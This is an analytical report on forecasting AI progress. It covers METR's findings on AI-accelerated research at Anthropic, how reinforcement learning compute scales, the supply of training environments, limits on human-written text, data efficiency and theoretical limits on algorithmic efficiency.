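Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In his full statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. If that report includes the evidence that METR could not publish, it would allow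 a better comparison with METR's figures.

Several forecasters changed their views after METR's findings. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt, who had expected much less speed-up in 2026, called the assessment a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years, and that Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that companies will build it within a year. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds also points to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation requires a self-sustaining feedback loop, and one doubling, measured over a single year at one company, isn't enough to tell whether the next doubling will come faster.

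## Prospects for reinforcement learning and post-training

Most estimates of algorithmic progress cover pretraining, but many recent gains came from a later stage, in which models learn to reason through reinforcement learning (RL). Companies spent very little on this stage at first, so they could quickly increase that spending many times over without adding much to their total training costs. Forecasts differ on what will happen once RL costs as much as pretraining.

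### How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical set-up. Developers start from a pretrained model and repeat one cycle thousands of times:

1. They draw a batch of problems whose answers a program can check, such as 48 competition maths questions.
2. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer.
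3. The program scores every solution, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training software subtracts the average score for that problem. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
5. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the solutions with positive scores and less likely to write the others.

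The model learns from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. When it solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 attempts are right in 85% of batches, and the scores after step 4 are all zero. All 16 are wrong equally often when it solves the problem 1% of the time, and the scores are again zero.

### Why its efficiency is hard to track

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for RL, and the few public figures don't form a trend. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) estimated RL compute at about 10^23 FLOP for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 10^20 for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both models scored well, but their developers had first trained them on worked solutions written by other companies' reasoning models, so the RL figures leave out part of the compute behind their performance. Even for DeepSeek-R1, the best documented case,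 Epoch AI put RL at about 20% of pretraining compute, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for its sister model R1-Zero. In February 2026, Epoch AI still considered the public data on post-training compute too sparse to estimate a reliable growth rate.

There is also no agreed curve to measure RL progress against. The usual measure, the compute saved at a fixed score, works for pretraining but fails when methods have different ceilings, as RL methods often do. If one method can never solve more than 52% of the test problems and another reaches 61%, the saving at a score of 55% is infinite. Meta used different measures when it presented its Muse Spark model in April 2026. It claimed it could reach the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, but it showed its RL progress as pass rates on the training problems, plotted against the number of training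 steps.

### The argument for a one-off gain

OpenAI trained o3 with ten times the compute of o1, its first full reasoning model, and released it four months later. Epoch AI thought the tenfold figure almost certainly covered only reasoning training, and argued that growth at that rate could last perhaps a year.

Suppose RL compute starts at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and the largest training runs use 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times as much. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months (1,000-fold a year) and the largest runs grow about fourfold a year, RL catches up in 11 months. It would take 8 months if each tenfold increase took three months, and 15 if each took five. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute.

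Events since then fit the first half of the argument. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed a chart suggesting that it had spent as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining. The second half, that progress might then slow, has not come true so far. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. Epoch AI had allowed for this, noting that most of the early gains might have come from better data and algorithms, which could keep improving after compute growth slowed.

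Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* was more optimistic about the small early RL budgets. It noted that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on R1's RL phase, and forecast much better results soon as companies raised their budgets a hundredfold or more.

### How much compute a given gain needs

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord concluded from OpenAI's charts that RL needs 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking. On AIME, a mathematics competition, o1's score rose from about 33% to 66% as RL compute grew 100-fold. Letting the model think 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%, nearly twice as many points. A chart for o3 showed a similar slope, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

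He then compared RL with pretraining, for which compute grew roughly 100-fold between successive GPT generations. Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times as much thinking. On his ratio, matching that gain through RL alone would take a millionfold rise in RL compute, at a million times the present training budget. For a company at Grok 4's level, he calculated, the electricity would equal five years of world production. He expected at most one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute.

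In forum replies to Ord's essay *How well does RL scale?*, one reader objected that RL raises the level at which longer thinking stops helping. The reader argued that compute for RL and compute for thinking are not interchangeable, because GPT-5 with a very large thinking budget is far better than GPT-4 with the same budget. Ord agreed that RL makes long reasoning useful and said most of its benefit came from this, but he objected that users must pay for the extra thinking with every query. He doubted that consumers paying about $1 a day would ever pay more than ten times that. The reader answered that a model able to finish much longer tasks would be worth much more.

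Another reader questioned the slope. Ord had linked the poor scaling to how little information RL extracts from each unit of compute. But a constant inefficiency would only shift the curve, which flattens only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. Ord noted one way this happens. The average solution grew roughly linearly during R1's training, from 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the compute per step rises like this, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. That halves the slope, though developers could partly avoid it by limiting the length of solutions. The reader guessed that RL compute would have to grow by the square of pretraining's growth factor, or somewhat less, whereas Ord's figures imply the cube.

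On Ord's figures, a tenfold rise in RL compute gives about the same improvement as a 2.2-fold rise in pretraining compute. The reader's guess is that matching a given rise in pretraining compute takes the square of that rise in RL compute, which makes the equivalent about 3.2-fold. Dividing either figure by the rise in total training compute gives the apparent saving. The difference between the two estimates matters less than the share of the budget that RL already takes.

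| RL compute relative to pretraining | Rise in total training compute | Apparent saving, Ord | Apparent saving, reader's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09x | 2.0x | 2.9x |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8x | 1.2x | 1.7x |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5x | 0.4x | 0.6x |

In the first row, a company that just spends more on RL appears to have found much better algorithms. In the last row, it would have done better to spend the money on pretraining. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats o1's large advantage over GPT-4o as an algorithmic gain because, as in the first row, OpenAI achieved it without much more training compute. Some of the fast software progress measured since 2024 is therefore likely a one-time gain.

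The table leaves out the benefit of longer thinking and assumes that pretraining can keep growing. If good text runs out, RL may be the better use of extra compute even if it yields little improvement per unit of compute. RL also teaches skills, such as using particular software, that models can hardly learn from ordinary text.

### What better methods change

Ord's slopes come from a single company's charts, and better methods can change them. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used for AI training) finding out which methods do. They described each run by a curve that flattens at high compute:

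$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R* is the share of test problems the model solves after compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling on *R*, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply *R* rises with compute. For the best recipe tested, *B* was about 2, which means that three times *C*_mid gives 90% of the possible gain and ten times gives 99%. Compute beyond that adds almost nothing, so further progress requires a higher ceiling.

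They tested changes mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and maths problems:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer formulas for turning scores into parameter changes | Higher ceiling |
| Writing new solutions while training continues, so that chips stand idle less | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| Longer solutions or larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
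| A much larger model | Beats the small model's result with a sixth of its RL compute |
| More attempts per problem and fewer problems per batch | Almost none |

The ScaleRL recipe combines only existing methods. Removing its parts one at a time barely changed the performance ceiling, and most variants only learned more slowly. The gains from separate improvements therefore overlap, much as Gundlach and colleagues found for pretraining.

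The curves also reduce the compute needed for experiments. Small runs can mislead in RL as they do in pretraining, but Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run and closely predicted the second half, even in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. This weakens the claim that algorithmic progress in RL requires full-scale experiments, though the forecast covered only a doubling of compute, far less than the millionfold increase Ord discusses.

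### Newer studies of scaling

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how reliable such forecasts are. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with RL for 200 steps, fitted both the flattening curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and then continued training to 350 steps, almost twice the compute. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps nearly perfectly. After that, the version trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the version trained on maths and code flattened out. Predictions were accurate for maths but poor for coding and planning.

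They also showed mathematically that both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited range. Ord's straight line and Khatri's ceiling could both describe the same data, so a good fit to either formula is weak evidence of what happens after another hundredfold increase.

Cheng and colleagues also compared a model's reasoning strategies before and after RL. On 240 questions, the trained model used fewer distinct strategies per question than the original (2.66 against 3.24), and 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts. That is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy the original model used 2% of the time would have a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. If RL mostly makes a model favour strategies it already has, how far RL can improve the model depends on pretraining. Training on maths also lowered scores on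 some other tasks, so a gain on one benchmark can overstate general progress.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies how more pretraining changes the RL curve, using chess models trained first on human play and then by RL. According to the paper, earlier studies took the pretrained model as given and did not examine this effect. Any forecast that treats pretraining and RL separately also leaves it out.

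*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found more regularity in two video-game environments. The team used small runs to predict good settings and performance for runs with up to 100 times the compute. The forecasts worked only when the team ranked agents against one another with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, because game scores rose too unevenly. In one game the best model size briefly shrank as compute grew, and Zheng and colleagues argue that some environments may have no scaling law. The result shows that RL performance can be predictable, but it comes from small networks learning games from scratch and may not hold for language models.

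### A jump and a steeper trend

An April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI gives the clearest sign that reasoning models changed the pace of AI progress. It covered four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked which best predicted the results of later models, mainly over the next six months. On the first three measures, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

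WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not targeted in RL training. However, it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

The jump is a one-time event, but the steeper slope could last or could be a temporary result of RL growing from almost nothing. Epoch AI's comparison can't easily settle which, because its candidate curves are straight, change slope or keep accelerating, and none speeds up and then returns to the old pace. For several of the measures, accelerating curves fitted about as well as two straight lines. Reasoning models arrived together with longer thinking and heavier RL, so the data don't show how much each contributed.

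Later models are a better test of whether the steeper slope came mainly from catch-up growth in RL compute, since in that case it should have begun to fall in late 2025 or 2026. Todd reported that outside estimates put Anthropic's Mythos on the faster post-2024 line of the Epoch index, and on Anthropic's own version, which is probably weighted more towards coding, it was well ahead. METR's later findings also suggest that the slope has not fallen. Catch-up growth alone is unlikely to explain this, so better RL methods, better training tasks or help from AI itself probably now account for part of the progress. At least for skills that a program can check, the steeper slope has lasted longer than a simple reading of the one-off argument allows, but not yet long enough to count as the new normal.

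### The supply of training environments

If compute no longer determines the rate of progress, the supply of tasks may determine it instead. A training environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it and a check on the result. For competition maths, the environment can be a question and its answer, but for office work or programming it can be a simulated computer with files and tools.

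Environments become less useful for training as the model learns to solve them. Khatri and colleagues improved their results by permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time. They had only about 53,000 maths problems and went through them repeatedly. Each stronger model needs harder problems, and Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied ones. Developers may also need many parallel experiments to learn which problems work, and estimates based on the final training run leave these experiments out.

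OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments, according to Epoch AI. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. Neither figure separates environments from other data. Checking a model's answers also takes compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) explains that a pass-or-fail score at the end takes little compute but gives the model little guidance, while a second model that grades each step gives more guidance but uses compute that could have gone into training.

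A shortage of environments would also make Ord's slope look worse than it has to be. When RL used little compute, buying more of it was easier than making more problems, so models may have trained too long on too few problems. The reader who disputed his slope expects companies to spend more on data as compute becomes the larger expense, which should bring RL's returns closer to those of pretraining. Another reply suggested that AI systems may learn to prepare environments themselves. The supply would then grow as AI improves, and the limit would shift to tasks whose results neither a program nor another model can reliably judge.

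## Getting more from limited training data

Pretraining depends on text that people have written. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows about 4x a year. If both trends continue, developers will run out of new text to train on before they run out of compute. Data efficiency, the performance a model reaches from a given amount of training data, would then matter more than it has so far.

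A method can improve data efficiency while reducing compute efficiency. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained many models on the same 100 million tokens. The usual recipe for that much text is a single pass with a model of about 7 million parameters. Using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes cut the prediction error by more than half, but took about 7,000 times the compute. That may be worthwhile for a developer with no more text, but a developer with plenty could reach the same error with far less compute by training on fresh data. Strict filtering does the opposite, saving compute by discarding text.

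### The stock of human text

In the Epoch AI study *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised June 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much public text exists and when a single training run would use all of it. To estimate the number of tokens on the indexed web, they multiplied the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by an average of about 7,000 bytes of text per page, then divided by 4 bytes per token.

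| Source | Trillions of tokens (median) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Pages that search engines index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 | – |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 | – |

Only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, but developers can train on it several times. These two adjustments nearly cancel. Keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and using it four times gives about 400 trillion, close to the study's effective stock. The largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4x a year. At that pace, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The full model gives a median date of 2028 for reaching that point, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

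Demand for training data grows so fast that a stock twice as large would last less than ten months longer. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that private messages and closed platforms would add about a year and a half, though training on them would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

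Some kinds of text are much scarcer than others. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English as scarce. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, filtering one public web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian.

The forecast window has now opened, but leading companies don't publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the stock of text they have used. Developers often train a small model on more text than is optimal for the training budget, because a small model costs less to run. Villalobos and colleagues thought that overtraining by a factor of 5 was reasonable and would bring forward the date when the stock runs out by a year. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* puts the factor at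 up to 100 for leading models. The amount of text rises with the square root of the factor, so overtraining by 100x would bring the date forward by more than two and a half years. But the AI Futures Project estimates that no training run in 2025 was substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which suggests that demand for text stopped growing for a while. Each year without growth pushes the date back by a year.

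### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with an error only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They summarised the results in a formula. If *U* is the amount of unique text and *R* the number of extra passes, the equivalent amount of fresh text is about

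$$D' = U\left[1 + 15\left(1 - e^{-R/15}\right)\right]$$

Training on the same text four times is worth as much as training once on 3.7 times as much text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times the original text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

Later experiments contradict the formula when the training text is repeated many times. Kim and colleagues found that after too many passes, a model fits the training text too closely and its error on new text rises. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same effect.

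Kim and colleagues then changed the recipe in two ways:

- They raised weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages overfitting, to as much as 30 times the usual setting. Larger models then kept improving on the same text.
- They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. One explanation for the gain is that each model happens to learn different features of the text.

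On 200 million tokens, they estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined method. That figure assumes unlimited compute for both, so any real run would gain less. Even a modest version, with eight models of 300 million parameters each making 16 passes over the data, uses roughly 3,800 times as much compute as one pass with a model of the usual size.

The best number of passes over a fixed collection of text depends on the size of the model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that it fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated text fell to half that of fresh text after about five passes for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300 tokens per parameter.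 Developers who keep enlarging their models on a fixed stock of text therefore get less out of each repetition. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, also affects how much repetition helps. Both studies used models of at most 2 billion parameters, much smaller than leading ones.

### Filtering and rewriting

Filtering removes duplicates, spam and badly extracted pages, so that more of the training compute goes to useful text. Developers of recent public datasets also train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. Villalobos and colleagues cite a filtered web dataset that produced better models than hand-picked sources did. They doubt that cleverer selection will add much more, because one such method helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and another helped about as much as adding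 20% more text.

Strict filtering also uses up the available text faster. Patel points out that a developer who keeps only the best text must train on it dozens of times, which gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. He suspects that large models need less filtering because they have the capacity to absorb poor text along with the good.

Adding text of another kind can help too. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code doubled the effective amount of data, even when they tested models only on ordinary language.

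Rewriting presents the same content in a new form. The simplest method splits the same words into different tokens on each pass, but Chai and Xiong found that this helps only when the data is repeated many times. A language model can also reword whole documents. Patel lists it as an open question how much better such rewording is than extra passes over the original.

### Synthetic data and distillation

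Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is not far from their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. But when a model is trained repeatedly on model output, its writing can become less varied and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where a program can check it, as in mathematics, programming and games. A model can generate many candidate solutions and the program can discard the wrong ones, so the remaining data can be better than the model's average output.

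Distillation gets more from each token of existing text. In ordinary training, the target is only the word that came next. A teacher model instead supplies a probability for every possible next word, and these probabilities show which wrong answers were nearly right. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one of the same size as each of them and kept 83% of the benefit of averaging the eight. The error also fell when they distilled a single model into a copy with the same design. Because teacher and student had the same text, this kind of distillation can't add facts that the text didn't contain.

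### Contests with fixed data

The BabyLM Challenge, one of two contests that reward data efficiency directly, began in 2023 and limits entrants to roughly the amount of language a child receives. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, with tracks for under 100 million and under 10 million words and a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the benchmarks concentrate on grammar because the organisers want to study how people learn language as well as find better training methods.

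Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reverses the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest error on unseen text wins, with almost no limit on compute in the main track. The first entry, in February, scored 3.402, meaning the model was about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. By late April the record was 3.001, equivalent to about 20 choices, but that run used about 350 times as much chip time. The baseline had taken 47 minutes, and in a track capped at one hour the score fell to 3.195, so about half of the improvement came from methods that needed hardly any extra compute.

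In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) at Q Labs save a copy of the model every two passes through the training data, train each new copy partly on the predictions of the one before, and combine the copies with learned weights. At 256 passes, this matched an ordinary model trained on about 12 times as much text. At 960 passes the multiple was 12.9, so nearly four times the compute improved data efficiency by less than 10%. The best result averages 128 copies, which must all run for every prediction, though 16 copies did nearly as well. Q Labs says it is an open question whether the winning techniques work on much larger datasets.

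### Better data as the main source of algorithmic progress

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that forecasters credit algorithms with all progress that growth in compute doesn't explain, when most of it in recent years came from better data. His main example is the Chinese model Qwen3, which is far more capable than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having a practically identical architecture and training set-up. He thinks the improvement came almost entirely from training on more text and on material closely matched to the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge presents this as experience in the field, without detailed evidence, and suggests training models with old and new recipes on old and new data to see which change matters more.

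Patel and his collaborators ran a version of that test, combining public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with datasets from the same years. The newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7, so data accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 44, so the savings partly overlap.

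The test probably favours better data over improvements to models. The runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, and small models benefit most from clean text. The benchmark consists mostly of fairly easy multiple-choice questions. Many improvements to models make very large runs possible, a benefit that can't show up at this scale. The result is compatible with the large gain that Gundlach and colleagues credited to the Transformer, because they measured errors in predicting text, which better data would hardly affect. Neither study estimates how much of the progress at the frontier comes from data.

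If Millidge is right, the forecast depends on where the better data comes from. Curating the web gives a one-off gain, since most of the datasets that Patel tested are selections from the same archive. The supply of expert-written data can keep growing, but it costs money. Millidge put the revenues of the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each, and thought it plausible that such spending was growing 3x to 4x a year. At 3.5x, their combined $2 billion would grow to more than $80 billion in three years. He moved his forecast for advanced AI slightly later because the need for so many expert examples suggests that current models lack a general ability to learn. The forum post *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, which shared his essay, predicts a slowdown once data runs out between 2028 and 2031.

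Ryan Greenblatt is more optimistic because many past improvements in data came from training small models on different selections of data and comparing the results, which automated researchers could do quickly. Millidge also saw signs in 2025 that new algorithms were starting to contribute more, which could make up for slower gains from data.

### Words heard by a child

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that successful models train on hundreds of times the language a person encounters in a lifetime. The gap is wider for large recent models. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, 120,000 times the 100 million words in BabyLM's larger track.

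The comparison with children shows that a learner can become fluent in a language from very few words, so today's methods are far from the limit for that skill. It doesn't show that a model could do everything it does now with as little text as a child gets. Children also see, touch and talk to people who respond to them, and they may be born with a bias towards the structures that languages use. Models learn law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, and 100 million words can't contain all of that.

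The Slowrun gives a rough idea of the remaining gap, since its 100 million tokens are about 80 million words. After 960 passes, Mandal and colleagues' models answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing would score about 25%.

### Skills that are hard to check

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, presents the case that a lack of data will hold back automated research. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, argues that AI research involves many skills that people learn only through experience, such as judging which experiments matter, coordinating parallel projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge has never been written down, so better use of existing data can't recover it. In his example, every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears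 a camera and explains the job aloud. Reed thinks collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt at training on them would fail, and many such delays would stretch the takeoff by several years.

Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI companies, sees a similar limit today. His company needs security specialists who can attack AI systems, and good ones are scarce. Synthetic data doesn't easily fill the gap, because a model can't generate good examples of a messy real-world task it understands poorly.

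Tom Davidson of Forethought gives the best reply. He argues that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that much better learning methods are possible, and that automated researchers could look for them. A system that had learned law, games and drug discovery from digital practice would probably have a general method of learning, and it might need only a small sample of human work to check that the method carries over to a new field. Davidson also expects companies to pay whatever it takes to get the data.

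Davidson's argument shows that such a method can exist, but it doesn't establish how soon anyone will find it. The teenager has also had 16 or more years of practice at seeing and moving before the first driving lesson. Reed expects automated researchers to be worst at inventing new learning methods, so the two disagree mainly about whether a better method would arrive before the shortage of examples slows the research. The evidence so far is mixed. METR tentatively saw no data bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, but the AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fell short on research taste, the kind of skill Reed thinks is hardest to teach.

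### Data efficiency in the forecasts

Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to get past the shortage of text, partly because the compute needed for a given performance was already falling about 2.5x a year and some of that gain, though they didn't know how much, came from using less data. Epoch AI's Anson Ho reports that he and his co-authors tried to measure how much of the gain came from data efficiency. They found that most of it did, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

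To replace 2.4x annual growth in training text, data efficiency would have to improve at the same rate. If data efficiency accounted for half of the 2.5x annual gain on a logarithmic scale, it would improve only about 1.6x a year. The 5.17-fold gain that Kim and colleagues project would cover a little under two years of growth, so developers would need another gain of that size about every two years.

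Most takeoff models either leave out data, as *GATE* does, or assume that it keeps pace with algorithms, as the AI Futures Model does. If Reed is right, the second assumption is too optimistic, most of all for research taste, which is one of the skills with the fewest good training examples.

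## How much efficiency is theoretically attainable

Better methods can't keep cutting the computing power needed for a skill forever, so a long-range forecast has to assume a point where the gains stop. Theorists have proven a few limits that apply to every learning system, but all of them are far from current practice. Forecasters' estimates rest mostly on a comparison with the human brain, and they range from a million-fold to ten quadrillion-fold remaining improvement, or 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

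### Limits on every learner

Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model with unlimited data would sometimes be wrong about the next word. The average uncertainty that remains is the entropy rate of the text, and no model's average prediction error can fall below it. This limits how well a model can predict text, but it doesn't determine how much compute a model needs to get close to that limit.

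There is also a statistical limit on how much a learner can infer from a given number of examples. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time. After 2,500 flips, the typical random error in the share of heads is one percentage point, as large as the bias, so any method needs several times as many flips to detect the bias reliably. Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many flips. However, a learner who already knows how the coin was made may need no flips. The limit depends on what the learner knows beforehand and on whether someone has selected informative examples.

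Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, apply the same reasoning to text:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, in proportion to *n*^(−β).
2. In a text of *P* tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about *P*^(−1/2). A model can therefore use only the context within a distance proportional to *P*^(1/2β).
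3. The avoidable uncertainty about the next token shrinks as *n*^(−γ) when the model can use *n* earlier tokens.
4. The avoidable error therefore falls as *P*^(−γ/2β).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ at 0.325 for a collection of simple stories. If β were 1, halving the avoidable error would take about 70 times as much text. Their predictions matched the results of small models trained on the stories and on Wikipedia articles. But the theory assumes that a model quickly learns everything within its usable range, and they expect simpler learners, such as shallow networks, to do worse. They also cite earlier work that beat power laws of this kind by selecting the training data.

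### Limits on particular methods

Other theories address why error falls so slowly as models grow. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats a network as learning a smooth function of *d* independent quantities. If the network divides the space of possible inputs into small cubes with sides of length *s* and fits a straight-line approximation inside each one, covering the space takes *N* = *s*^(−*d*) cubes, and the squared error in each is proportional to *s*⁴. If the number of cubes grows with the number of parameters, the error falls as *N*^(−4/*d*).

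Error falls more slowly with added parameters when the data has more dimensions. For image classifiers, the measured exponent was about 0.5, so halving the error took four times as many parameters. For language models it was about 0.076, which implies roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 dimensions inside GPT-type models, which predicts an exponent of at most 0.044, so the models improved faster than the simple approximation guarantees. The formula gives the rate that one simple method is guaranteed to reach, but a better method might exceed it, because a function with a simple hidden structure can be much easier to learn.

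*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) proves an upper limit on the error of smooth models that fit all their training data. The limit falls as training examples are added, because the distance from a new case to the nearest training example shrinks. If the data has ten dimensions, halving that distance takes 1,024 times as many examples. A learner that found a description of the data with fewer dimensions would improve faster.

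According to Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, the exponents are the same for all of today's language models, because they follow from general features of the design and barely depend on the data. When developers choose the best model size for each budget, the error is

$$L = \frac{c}{C^{1/6}} + L_0$$

where *C* is training compute, *L*₀ is the floor set by the text and *c* depends on the architecture and the data. Better methods reduce *c*, and small reductions save a great deal of compute. Halving *c* cuts the compute for a given error 64-fold, and a 10,000-fold saving needs *c* to fall only 4.6-fold. The theory gives no minimum for *c*. Liu and Gore fitted the formula to several families of Transformers and found good agreement, but they call the idea a hypothesis that needs more testing.

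Other evidence on the exponent is mixed:

- Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured an exponent of 0.31 with an advanced optimiser and 0.12 with plain gradient descent, in a simplified mathematical model. Halving the error would then take about 9 times as many parameters instead of more than 300.
- *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) proves that a change of optimiser can improve the exponent in a similar simplified model. It also cites evidence that the widely used optimiser Adam mainly improves the constant.
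- A test on small Transformers in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) found an exponent for compute of 0.021 with a variant of Adam and 0.005 with plain gradient descent.
- *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys earlier measurements, including one where better optimisers lowered the whole error curve without changing its slope. It gives an exponent of 0.154 for the avoidable error, close to Liu and Gore's one sixth.

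A better constant in a scaling law saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, while a better exponent would save a larger proportion at larger scales, as the Transformer does. Neither possibility implies that algorithmic efficiency is close to a limit.

### Why proven limits on computation are weak

Any learner must at least read its data, which sets a minimum on the compute it needs. This minimum is too low to affect a forecast, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens uses almost 7 trillion operations per token, trillions of times more than reading requires.

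Proving a higher minimum for the computation required is very hard. Training a model to a target score is a problem whose answers are quick to check, because a computer only has to run the model on the data. Nobody has proved that any specific problem of this kind needs a circuit with more than a few operations per bit of input. Stronger results exist, but they either apply to a restricted class of algorithms or rely on unproven assumptions, such as that certain codes are unbreakable. They also tend to concern the hardest cases, such as learning to predict the output of a secure cipher, and may not apply to ordinary language, which nobody designed to hide its patterns.

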